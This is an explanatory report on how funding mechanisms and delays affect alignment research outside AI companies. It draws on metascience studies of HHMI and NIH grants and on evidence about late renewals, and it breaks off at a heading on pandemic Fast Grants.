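# How grant mechanisms and timelines affect the pace and kind of alignment research

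## How alignment research outside the AI companies is funded

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The large AI companies fund their own alignment teams. Researchers elsewhere depend on money from foundations, government agencies, rich donors and sometimes the AI companies. These funders differ in how they choose what to fund, how long they take to decide and how long their money lasts. Metascience researchers empirically study how people fund, organise and do science, including whether such differences change which research happens and how soon. Timing matters more than usual in alignment research because AI systems keep improving, and methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

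### Who does the work and who pays

Much of the alignment research outside the AI companies happens in universities. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund for this work with outside partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists among the first grantees economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team trying to make model training more predictable. Nonprofit laboratories do much of the rest. One of them, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Some researchers work alone, as Joseph Bloom had for six months when two donors gave him $25,000 in July 2023, which paid for six months more, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Independent researchers like Bloom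 may have no income while they wait for a grant, whereas professors usually have a salary.

Philanthropy pays for most alignment research outside the AI companies. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of the field's funders published by Manifund, a platform on which donors fund public proposals. Many of the figures are estimates.

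| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders together | about 32 | about 138 |
| Sum, with some double counting | about 566 | about 1,850 |

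Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 sum, so its internal procedures affect the whole field. Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving that year is $409 million, which includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and projects over $1 billion for 2026.

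These totals are upper limits on funding for alignment research, because they also include policy work, security, training courses and events, with no separate figure for the research. The same is true of the total in Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, which in November 2026 listed more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion, the earliest from 2007. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the subject labels in Trace, and that the totals for funders who do not report are guesses.

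Governments pay less, mostly through universities and open competitions. UK AISI's fund, the Alignment Project, reached £27 million, including its partners' money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for one year. The companies also pay for outside work directly. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. Leading developers and philanthropic partners also set up an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million in late 2023, whose second group of grantees was chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

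Philanthropic and company money are less separate than the table suggests, because researchers who work outside the AI companies may still be funded by wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, are also heavily exposed to AI. He therefore asks what a crash in AI valuations would do to safety funding.

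### The mechanisms

*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022), a review of the economics of research grants, defines a grant, roughly, as an upfront payment for research whose results nobody can specify in a contract beforehand. The funder pays before knowing whether the work will succeed and cannot ask for the money back if it fails.

With a prize, the funder instead announces rules and pays once somebody has produced the result. The funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, and many more people can try. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better film-recommendation algorithm, over 2,000 teams entered. But Netflix could measure success by a single number, the error in the predictions, and give every team the same data. Azoulay and Li doubt that much exploratory research allows this. Entrants also have to support themselves until they win. Retroactive funding also pays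 for finished work, but the funder doesn't have to set a target in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded $75,000 retroactively by the end of September 2026.

Most alignment funding still comes as grants. An open call, or request for proposals, invites applications by a deadline, usually on stated topics. A rolling application has no deadline or funding round. For a fast grant, the application is short and the funder promises a decision within days or a few weeks. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026, offers grants of up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and answers in five days on average. For its career-transition grants of up to $200,000, the form takes 45 minutes and the answer takes 12 days.

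Funds that accept applications at any time often decide quickly, but a fund can do either without the other. Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund with part-time evaluators, accepts applications at any time but judges them in batches. Its first batch closed on 23 August 2026, and anyone who applied the next day went into a second batch due to close in mid-December.

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget, and they make grants from it on their own judgement, without a committee. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million through Manifund in 2025. Manifund argues that people notice opportunities in their own networks that a full-time grantmaker would miss, and that a well-placed person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. It made this argument while raising money for the programme, and its evidence is a list of the grants that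 turned out best.

A fellowship supports a person for a fixed term, often with mentoring and computing resources, and leaves the project partly open. Institutional funding supports an organisation for several years and largely lets it decide how to spend the money. Coefficient Giving's three-year, $25.6 million general support grant to BlueDot in 2025 was institutional funding. BlueDot makes fast grants itself, so the same money can pass through two mechanisms and be counted twice in the totals above, although the researcher who finally receives it deals only with the second mechanism.

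### From an idea to money that can be spent

Total delay is the time from having a fundable idea to being able to spend the money on it. The researcher may have to wait for a call to open, write the application, wait for the answer, sign a contract, receive the payment, and then hire people to do the work. Funders advertise the decision time, which is the time from submitting the application to receiving the answer.

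A hypothetical researcher planning a project that needs one engineer could apply either to an annual call or to a fast-grant programme.

| Part of the delay | Annual call (weeks) | Fast grant (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the call to open | 16 | 0 |
| Writing | 4 | under 1 day |
| Decision time | 12 | 1 |
| Contracting and payment | 8 | 3 |
| Hiring | 8 | 8 |
| Total delay | 48 | 12 |

The annual call advertises a decision in 12 weeks, but the researcher's full delay is 48 weeks. The fast grant cuts this to 12. Of the 36 weeks saved, 16 come from having no call to wait for and 11 from the quicker decision. Hiring takes up eight of the remaining 12 weeks, and no reform of the funder's procedures will shorten hiring much. If the researcher could do the work alone, the fast grant would take four weeks in all.

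Grantees can face further delays after a funder approves their application. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, aims to finish the grant process within eight months of the application deadline. The University of Cambridge's *Preparing and setting up an EC grant* splits this into five months for the result and three for signing the agreement. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards a mathematicians' institute for AI safety only 12 days after the first conversation, but the founder then had to set up the institute. In explaining why it wants to give early, Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to hire and expand, however much money they have.

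Waiting for a call can be the least predictable part. When UK AISI announced its first grantees it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. The later page UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Decision dates slip as well. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and promised decisions in the summer, yet by 1 November Manifund could find no announced winners. (The foundation may have told applicants privately.)

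Funders also reject most applicants, who then have to start again elsewhere. UK AISI funded 60 projects out of more than 800 applications, about one in thirteen. In 2026, the new initiative grantmaking.ai funded 33 out of 581 in a $1 million round. A researcher who succeeds on the third attempt has waited for three decisions, and funders' average decision times don't include that combined wait.

A grant's duration, the period over which a researcher may spend the money, does not depend on how long the grant takes to arrive. Together they determine when the researcher must apply for the next grant to avoid a gap in pay. If a grant lasts six months and the next takes three months to arrive, the researcher must apply by the halfway point.

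Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed a national sample of American professors about how they value the size and duration of grants. The median grant at these professors' institutions is $300,000 over three years. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant's value to a researcher is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D the duration and γ the weight on money, and they estimated γ at about 0.8. Under this estimate, making a grant 1% larger raises its value to the researcher by 0.8%, while making it 1% longer raises its value by only 0.2%. The average professor would give up roughly $50,000 to spread a grant over one more year. The estimate may not apply to independent alignment researchers. In the survey, the preference for money over time was strongest among people who could easily find other funding and were less averse to risk, whereas an independent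 researcher living from grant to grant often can't easily find other funding or tolerate much risk.

### Why the output of two programmes cannot settle which is better

Counting the papers grantees publish can give the wrong idea of which grants produced more research. Suppose one programme gives five-year grants to ten established researchers, and another gives small, fast grants to ten newcomers. In the following year, the established researchers publish 50 papers in total and the newcomers publish 20. If the established researchers would have published 40 of theirs anyway, using other money, and the newcomers none, then the long grants caused 10 papers and the fast grants caused 20.

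A treatment effect is the change that money makes in what the same people do. A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because a mechanism attracts or picks different people or projects. In the example, selection accounts for a gap of 40 papers in favour of the long grants, and treatment for a gap of ten the other way. A simple count shows only the net difference of 30. A funder may want a selection effect, because it can reach people whom other funders overlook, but it still needs to distinguish that effect from treatment.

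Myers and Tham tried to isolate how a grant's design affects what its recipients do. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants made professors less concerned with speed. A realistic change in a grant's design, of 15 to 30%, moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that design matters more for who applies than for what recipients then do. Their evidence covers only what professors said they would do, and it doesn't measure the effect of delay because the hypothetical money arrived at once.

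The cleaner method is to compare researchers who got money with similar ones who did not. Rejected applicants are often weaker, so comparing them with winners tends to overstate the grant's effect. Azoulay and Li recommend awarding grants at random, if necessary only among applicants who have passed a quality bar, or else comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. Even then, a grant can help a researcher more than it helps the field, for example by letting her publish a result shortly before a rival would have.

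Alignment funders rarely have comparisons that show what would have happened without a grant, so their success stories may not show how much the grant mattered. For example, Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 in 2023 to Apollo Research, which went on to test models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But Apollo already had $2 million from other funders by then, and Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting than some of its others. The useful questions about any funding mechanism are who decides, how long the researcher waits, how much money comes and for how long, what conditions it carries, what work followed, and what would have happened without it. Funders can usually answer all but the last from their own records. The best attempts to answer the last come from biomedicine, where economists have matched scientists funded in one way with similar scientists funded in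 another.

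## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

The best known of these comparisons is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It followed eminent American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, and similar scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI supports its investigators for long periods and lets them change direction, while NIH ties its money to a plan. The HHMI scientists wrote many more highly cited papers. Manso had also built a model of why terms like HHMI's might lead people to try riskier things.

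### Why paying for early results discourages exploration

In the model from Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011), a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. She can use a known method, whose chance of success is p, or a new method, whose chance of success is unknown. At first she expects the new method to be worse, but if it succeeds once, she raises her estimate of its chance of success to s, which is higher than p. Trying the new method first is worthwhile when its initial estimated chance of success is at least p − p(s − p)/(1 + s − p). The subtracted term is how much of her chance of success in the first period she should be willing to give up to learn something useful for the second.

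Suppose the known method works half the time. The new method either always works or never does, and the researcher thinks there is a 35% chance that it works. Using the known method twice gives one success on average. If she starts with the new method, she expects 0.35 successes in the first period. In the second she expects another 0.35, because she keeps a method that has worked, plus 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, because after a failure she goes back to the known method. The total is 1.025, so the new method is worth trying even though it will probably fail. (The formula puts the minimum chance at one third, which 35% just clears.)

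Whether she tries it depends on what the funder rewards. The table shows her expected reward, assuming each success that counts is worth one unit to her.

| What the funder rewards | Known method in both periods | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success, with both periods guaranteed | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Every success, with a second period only if the first succeeds | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Only success in the second period, with both periods guaranteed | 0.50 | 0.675 |

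A short grant that the funder renews only after good results resembles the middle row, where the researcher does better by staying with what she knows. In the last row, she loses nothing by failing early and gains by succeeding late, so exploring is clearly the better choice.

The example leaves out laziness, which Manso's full model includes. A researcher who can't lose her funding may not work. The threat of losing it helps exploration by deterring shirking, but hinders it by pushing researchers back to the safe method. Manso finds that either effect can be stronger. His best contract for exploration may even pay for an early failure, and it pays more for failure followed by success than for success followed by failure. It also requires the funder to commit to the second period in advance and to give prompt feedback so that the researcher knows whether to carry on.

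Funders often can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher didn't work hard. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this problem in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. Science has to reward discoveries to make people work, but the more a researcher's living depends on discoveries, the less willing she will be to take on a project that may produce none. They argue that this conflict helps explain why funders complain of too few risky proposals.

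A laboratory experiment supported Manso's predictions. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the "previous manager" described a decent strategy in the business district, but the best strategy was to move to the school and change almost everything about the product. Of the participants paid a fixed wage, 60% ended at the best location, compared with 40% of those who received half of all their profits. In a third group, who received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, 80% did. Participants on a fixed wage also explored a lot, but less systematically, with 55% keeping careful notes compared with 82% of the third group. Freedom from early judgement therefore worked better when people could also earn more later.

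Ederer and Manso then told some participants on the third contract that the game would end after ten rounds if their early profits were too low. Only 45% of them found the best location, compared with 65% of those who would be paid if the game ended early. The session took about an hour and participants earned $24 on average, so although the experiment shows that people respond to these incentives in a game, it doesn't show how much the incentives matter in a scientific career.

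### The 73 Howard Hughes investigators

HHMI and NIH differed on nearly every point that matters in Manso's model. The standard NIH grant is called an R01.

| | HHMI investigator | Holder of an NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, often renewed | Three to five years |
| Research plan | Free to change; HHMI urges risk-taking | Specific aims, fixed in advance |
| Early failure | HHMI tolerates it | It endangers renewal |
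| If the funder does not renew | Two more years of support | The money stops at once |
| Amount | Generally larger | Generally smaller |

Azoulay and colleagues took 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995 and followed their work until 2006. Because HHMI picks people who are already stars, the economists compared them with two groups stronger than the average NIH grantee: 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, and 92 holders of NIH's MERIT award, which extends funding for highly promising projects.

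The prizewinners still differed in how closely their earlier records resembled those of HHMI appointees. The economists adjusted for this with propensity-score weighting. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, then gave more weight to comparison scientists with higher estimates.

They combined the weighting with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the HHMI scientists had gone from four top papers each before appointment to seven afterwards, and the comparison scientists from four to five. The HHMI group gained three and the others gained one, so the estimated effect of HHMI would be two papers per scientist. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent between the groups, but it works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without HHMI.

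According to MIT News's 2009 summary of the working paper, the HHMI scientists wrote twice as many papers in the most-cited 5% of their fields as the prizewinners did, and three times as many in the most-cited 1%. The gap shrinks once the economists adjust for differences between the two groups of scientists. They then estimate that the HHMI scientists wrote 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1%, which is about double instead of triple.

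The HHMI scientists also wrote 35% more papers that were cited less, allowing for age, than anything they had published before their appointment. They published 39% more papers altogether, so the extra volume alone would produce roughly that many more failures. The share of their papers that failed hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about two fifths. People often cite the extra failures as a sign of risk-taking, because a programme that had merely picked better scientists should have produced fewer. But the results are consistent with both bolder research and research that was simply better funded.

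The direction of their work is more informative. The economists measured how far the keywords describing each article differed from those of the scientist's earlier articles. The HHMI scientists introduced about 10% more variety into their keywords than the prizewinners did, and a wider range of journals cited them. The difference in keywords is modest, and the economists concede that a new keyword is a rough measure of a new idea. The HHMI scientists also trained more future winners of early-career prizes, 1.13 each compared with 0.24, although a famous laboratory attracts better students whatever its funding terms.

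The HHMI scientists had a smaller advantage over the MERIT holders. The two groups wrote about the same number of papers in the top 5%, but the HHMI scientists wrote 50% more in the top 1%. The gap may have been smaller because MERIT holders also had longer funding, or because NIH, in choosing its most promising projects, had picked scientists more like those HHMI picks.

This uncertainty affects the whole study because an HHMI appointment changes several things at once. The scientist gets more money, can hire more people, and has longer to work with fewer restrictions. She also gets a famous title, which may bring citations to papers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. And the HHMI selectors may have known about promising unpublished results, which weighting by past publications can't capture. The study gives good reason to think that the HHMI package as a whole helped these scientists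 produce more outstanding work, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit a funder would get by copying only the five-year term. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper was "the first word on the topic, not the last", and that he wasn't proposing to turn NIH into HHMI. Narrower, shorter projects refine earlier breakthroughs, and he called the right mix of these and HHMI-style funding an open question.

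### A survey with randomised grants

The survey by Myers and Tham separates two parts of the package, grant size and length, by randomly varying both in hypothetical grants. They emailed 131,672 professors, and about 3% completed the survey, leaving 4,175 usable responses. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. Each professor chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow. Sixty-one percent chose to enlarge ongoing projects and 53% to pursue riskier ones. Only 17% chose to make their work more accurate or reliable.

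Myers and Tham avoid the HHMI study's selection problem by assigning grant lengths at random. Overall, longer grants had no detectable effect on whether professors chose riskier projects. But doubling a grant's length raised willingness to take risks by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Longer grants increased it least among the fifth of the sample outside the tenure system. Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant is little help to a professor whose employer will judge her work before the grant ends.

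Larger grants led more professors to expand what they were already doing. Raising the grant from $100,000 to $2 million increased the share who chose this by about eight percentage points. It also lowered the share who chose new directions by about five points, although that drop is no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham correct for testing ten effects at once. One explanation they offer is that a new line of work needs scarce inputs that money can't quickly buy, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. If they are right, the larger sums that HHMI pays probably don't explain why its scientists changed direction more.

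In 2015, one of the NIH institutes introduced an award that ran about 30% longer than its usual grants and paid somewhat less in total. By the survey's estimates, receiving this award instead of a standard grant would change a professor's chance of choosing any given strategy by only about one percentage point. Some recipients welcomed the stability, while others feared having to lay off staff. That fear fits the professors' reluctance to give up much money for a longer grant. The mix of grants funders offer suggests that they value length more than professors do.

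### Stated plans against actual careers

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because one extra grant can have a small effect even if changing the terms on which a scientist works has a large one. The survey varied money and time but held freedom constant, since every professor could spend the imaginary grant on any project. It also didn't vary what would happen to a professor after a failure, which is the central feature of Manso's theory. HHMI did change this, through lenient reviews and two years of support after a refused renewal. The imaginary grant also added to the professor's existing funding, whereas an HHMI appointment can become the basis of a whole laboratory.

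The survey is a proper experiment, but it measures only hypothetical behaviour. Professors could say they would take risks without facing the consequences, and the questions covered which strategies they would favour, not how much research they would produce. The HHMI study covers real careers over more than a decade, but it is not an experiment. The survey deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether a longer grant by itself makes researchers bolder, because only the survey isolates grant length. Its result for tenured professors is a qualified yes, which agrees with the HHMI result, since the HHMI scientists mostly had tenure or were clearly on the way to it.

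A field experiment with real grants would provide stronger evidence, but Myers and Tham judged one prohibitively expensive. They also found that funders' existing grants vary too little to provide natural experiments. HHMI has meanwhile lengthened its terms from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an article on science philanthropy, recommends long, flexible awards, citing comparisons between HHMI and NIH scientists. If the survey is right, the two extra years will have less effect than the freedom HHMI investigators already had.

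### Alignment researchers without tenure

Neither study included alignment researchers as a group, so anything they suggest about alignment funding is inference. The most relevant finding is probably that longer grants did least for professors outside the tenure system. Few people who do alignment research outside the AI companies have tenure. Those at nonprofits depend on their employer's next grant, and independent researchers depend on their own, so their position resembles that of those professors. Extending such a researcher's grant from six months to a year may spare her some applications without making her work bolder, if she still needs publishable results by the ninth month to get the next grant. The comparison isn't exact, because some alignment researchers could take a well-paid job at an AI company if their project failed, and this may give them some of the security that tenure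 gives a professor.

If the theory holds for alignment researchers, the terms of renewal matter more than the length of the first grant. A funder who wants risky work could promise in advance to judge a renewal on how well the researcher tested an idea, whether or not the idea worked. It could also promise several months of pay after a refusal, as HHMI does on a larger scale and as the cushioned ending did in the lemonade experiment. This costs little for a small grant and would also protect researchers from gaps in funding, which are harmful in themselves. The funder would still face the difficulty that Gross and Bergstrom identify, which is knowing the field well enough to recognise when a failed project was done well. A specialist who follows the work closely can do this more easily than a committee reading a final report.

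Longer funding can also slow research, which is a bigger drawback in alignment than in most of biology. In the survey, doubling a grant's length lowered the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points. Unlike the effect on risk, this one was statistically clear. Slower work may be better, but it took 11 to 13 years of publications to show the benefits in the HHMI study, and a method for overseeing today's AI models may be obsolete long before then. Long, tolerant funding therefore seems best suited to alignment questions that will still matter when the models have changed, such as the mathematical theory of how systems learn goals. For work on a particular generation of models, a researcher may lose more by starting late than she gains from a long grant.

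## What late renewals did to NIH-funded laboratories

A longer grant also means fewer renewals. At each renewal, there may be a funding gap between the end of one grant and the start of the next, even if the funder eventually agrees to continue. HHMI's terms largely protect its investigators from these gaps, but scientists who depend on NIH grants have no such protection. Economists have tracked what happens to their laboratories when a renewal comes late.

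### From one R01 to the next

An R01 grant usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist can apply to renew it for another four or five. *Timelines & Due Dates*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute that covers allergy and infectious diseases, says that a successful first application typically takes 8 to 20 months from the due date to the award. Ten to twelve months is usual, according to NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date*. A scientist who applied for a renewal in June 2024 could expect to start in April 2025 if nothing went wrong. Refusals can take longer, because NIH generally sends them about 14 months after an advisory council considers the application (NIH, 2026), although a poor score from the reviewers often makes the outcome clear earlier.

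Scientists apply for renewal a year or two before their money runs out, which leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails. Even a strong application can be delayed, because Congress rarely passes a budget before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. NIH has traditionally kept paying for grants already under way while holding back some new grants and renewals until it knew how much it could spend. Some of its institutes are more cautious than others. During the government shutdowns of fiscal year 1996, the cancer institute was late with more than 40% of its R01 renewals and NIAID with just over 10%.

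### Late and punctual laboratories compared

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used these delays as a natural experiment, a comparison between groups that formed without a researcher assigning them. NIH renewed every R01 in the sample, but a little over 20% of the renewals came more than 30 days after the old grant expired. Tham compared the laboratories with late renewals to those whose money arrived on time. Because both groups had won renewal, the study avoids the usual problem of comparing winners with rejected applicants.

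Tham tracked monthly spending in the accounts of 31 universities and separated laboratories with one R01 from those with several. The median single-grant laboratory paid four people and spent about $17,000 a month, mostly on wages. When a single-grant laboratory's renewal was late, its spending began to fall three months before the old grant expired, relative to laboratories renewed on time. Spending was 96% lower in the worst month and took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Over the 16 months starting three months before expiry, the late laboratories spent 52% less. Most of the cut was in pay, and in the month after expiry they paid 87% fewer people from NIH grants.

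Part of the early difference probably comes from laboratories renewed on time spending ahead, since universities can let a scientist spend money up to 90 days before a new grant begins, at the university's own risk. Tham also measured spending on a roughly logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to laboratories that drop to zero, so the 96% is better read as a sign that many laboratories nearly stopped spending than as an exact average cut. People who disappear from the NIH payroll may still have a job, such as teaching. But a year after expiry, postgraduate researchers from late single-grant laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely than their counterparts to be paid from any research grant.

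Tham found no detectable effect on publications in a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals. Scientists may write up old results while they wait, and universities may cover some of the missing funding. Papers also appear so irregularly that the effect of a few lost months is hard to detect. Tham considers the estimates too imprecise to be conclusive, but for single-grant laboratories they seem to rule out an average fall of more than about 3%. The evidence that gaps reduce the amount of published research is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence that they cause people to lose their jobs.

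### Where the staff went

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) tracked the people who had worked in these laboratories by linking university payrolls to US tax and employment records. The data covered about 4,200 people in 600 single-R01 laboratories and 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with several R01s, and showed who still had US earnings up to five years after the old grant expired.

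After a late renewal, staff of single-R01 laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings. Even in laboratories whose grants were renewed on time, the share of staff without US earnings rose by 8.1 points, from 4.2% in the year before expiry to 12.3% five years after it. Tham and colleagues describe the effect of lateness as an increase of almost 40%, which is the extra 3 points divided by this 8.1-point rise.

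The share without US earnings rose most among graduate students and postdocs, by 6.1 percentage points. The economists found no effect on faculty, most of whom have long-term contracts with their universities. They then checked the 2020 Census, which tries to count everyone living in the United States, for the people without US earnings. About half of the extra people without earnings, and 70% of those who were students or postdocs, were absent from it and had probably left the country. Few of them seem to have kept publishing from abroad, although it is hard to distinguish someone who publishes only every few years from someone who has stopped.

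Staff of late laboratories who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than staff of laboratories renewed on time. They also changed university jobs more often and were no more likely to move into industry, so the funding gap doesn't seem to have pushed them into better-paid work. The earnings result is less certain than the employment result because it covers only people who had US earnings every year, and a late grant affects who is in that group. Staff of late laboratories also left universities sooner, but within about two years a similar share of staff from the other laboratories had left, so some of the disruption was in when people left.

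Laboratories with several R01s came through much better, as the two studies' estimates show.

| Effect of a late renewal | One R01 | Several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| Grant spending in the worst month | Down 96% | Roughly stable |
| People paid in the month after expiry | Down 87% | Down 22% |
| Staff with no US earnings, over five years | Up 3 points | No clear change |
| Earnings of staff who kept working in the US | Down 20% | Down about 6%, barely distinguishable from zero |

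A scientist with a second grant can move salaries onto it while she waits for the first to be renewed. The contrast between single-grant and multiple-grant laboratories also makes the results more believable. NIH doesn't choose at random which renewals to delay, and it may fund the projects it likes best first. But if late laboratories were simply worse run, staff in the multiple-grant group should have suffered too. The late single-grant laboratories had also published more than the punctual ones beforehand, about 12 papers a year compared with 9. Adjusting for how many times a scientist resubmitted her application hardly changed the estimates. The two studies share an author and a source of payroll data, so the second extends the first more than it independently checks it.

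### Why short gaps did as much damage as long ones

Tham and colleagues found no sign that longer funding gaps harmed laboratories more than shorter ones. The share of staff without US earnings rose by 4.5 percentage points after gaps of 30 to 90 days and by 1.1 points after longer gaps, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates are too rough to show that shorter gaps are worse, and earnings fell by a similar amount in both cases.

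The likely reason is that nobody in the laboratory knows at the start how long the gap will be. A postdoc with rent to pay has to start looking for work straight away. One of the six laboratory heads whom the economists interviewed lost a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came. Another described a union contract that requires the university to warn staff six months ahead if it has not secured their funding. People whose grant then arrives on time also get these warnings, and a comparison of late and punctual laboratories doesn't capture the departures that result. These estimates may therefore understate the effect of uncertain renewals.

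Universities sometimes provide bridge funding, temporary money to cover a gap. The laboratory heads said the amounts were usually too small to keep people on. A grants administrator told Tham it was easier to get internal money for essentials such as live animals than for salaries.

Neither study can separate the harm of having no money from the harm of not knowing when it will come, and the remedies differ. If uncertainty causes most of the harm, a funder can prevent much of it by giving an early and reliable answer. If the problem is that the laboratory can't meet its payroll, it needs a loan or a reserve. Tham and colleagues suggest both kinds of remedy, along with more fellowships that belong to the trainee and don't depend on one laboratory's grant.

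### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

NIH has since gone through a much larger disturbance. According to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, NIH awarded roughly 64,000 grants in fiscal year 2024, just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. It spent its whole grants budget in both of the later years, but awarded much of the money late in the year. By the end of March 2026, it had made 54% fewer competitive awards (new grants and renewals like those Tham studied) than by the same point in 2024. By the end of September, the gap had narrowed to 2%, compared with 19% a year earlier.

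A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 caused part of the delay. *Data Show Dramatic Slowdown in NIH Grantmaking*, Agarwal's analysis for the Association of American Universities, also cites the loss of nearly 20% of NIH's staff and reports that the White House budget office held back money until March 2026.

The number of grants also fell because NIH began paying for more projects in full at the start instead of year by year. Suppose an agency has $2 million a year, and each grant costs $500,000 a year for four years. Three grants already under way take $1.5 million. The remaining $500,000 can start one new grant if the agency pays yearly, but it covers only a quarter of a grant if the agency pays in full. The shortage eases once the old commitments run out, but until then fewer people get funded. The number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885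 in 2025, according to the NIH figures in AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Researchers who receive their money in full don't face the risk of late yearly payments.

Late renewals have become more common. NIH normally releases each year's funding for a running grant after a routine progress report, without a new competition. In *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ*, Scott and Ross (2026) counted 912 of these renewals that were more than 60 days late in fiscal year 2023, out of about 50,000 a year. In 2025 there were 2.9 times as many. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 3,672 projects went through such a delay, and 407 were still waiting at the end of that period. These scientists had already won their grants, so many would have had little reason to prepare for a delay.

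Nobody has yet measured how the slowdown affected careers, as Tham and colleagues did for earlier delays. Their estimates may be too low for the slowdown, because a second NIH grant protects a laboratory less when NIH is late with everything. Scott and Ross found no clear pattern in which ongoing grants were late. If further work confirms this, economists could again make a fair comparison between laboratories whose funding was late and those whose funding was on time.

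### Alignment groups with one main funder

A small alignment nonprofit that depends on one large grant is in much the same position as a laboratory with one R01. If the renewal is late, the nonprofit has no other budget from which to pay salaries. Its director may be at greater risk than the faculty in these studies, who had the support of their universities. Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money suggests that many alignment groups depend heavily on a single funder. Private funders don't have to wait for Congress, so the NIH figure of one late renewal in five can't be used to estimate how often these groups face gaps. But some individual alignment researchers have been paid late, so gaps do occur, and staff with bills to pay will probably react much as laboratory staff did.

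A funding gap could affect alignment researchers' careers quite differently from those of biomedical trainees. Well-paid jobs at AI companies give some alignment researchers security, but they also make it harder for a nonprofit to keep an engineer during a gap. An engineer who joins a company's alignment team still stays in the field, whereas many of the biomedical trainees seem to have left research. The loss of a working team is therefore the finding most likely to carry over to alignment research, and the 20% fall in earnings the least likely.

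The cushion in these studies was a second grant, also from NIH, so the results don't show that every group needs a second funder. Two grants from the same foundation with different end dates might give a group some of the same protection, although laboratories with several R01s were also about twice as large, which may have helped them too. A second funder would add protection against trouble at the first, such as the NIH slowdown, but less against a crash in AI valuations if both funders' wealth is tied to AI.

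A funder could also insure its grantees directly. Suppose it supports 20 groups, each with a monthly payroll of $50,000, and four of them face a three-month gap at renewal. Covering their salaries would take $600,000. If the funder deducted this from the renewed grants, it would lose money only on groups it did not renew, and those groups would have had three months to help their staff find other work.

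## Fast Grants during the Covid-19 pandemic

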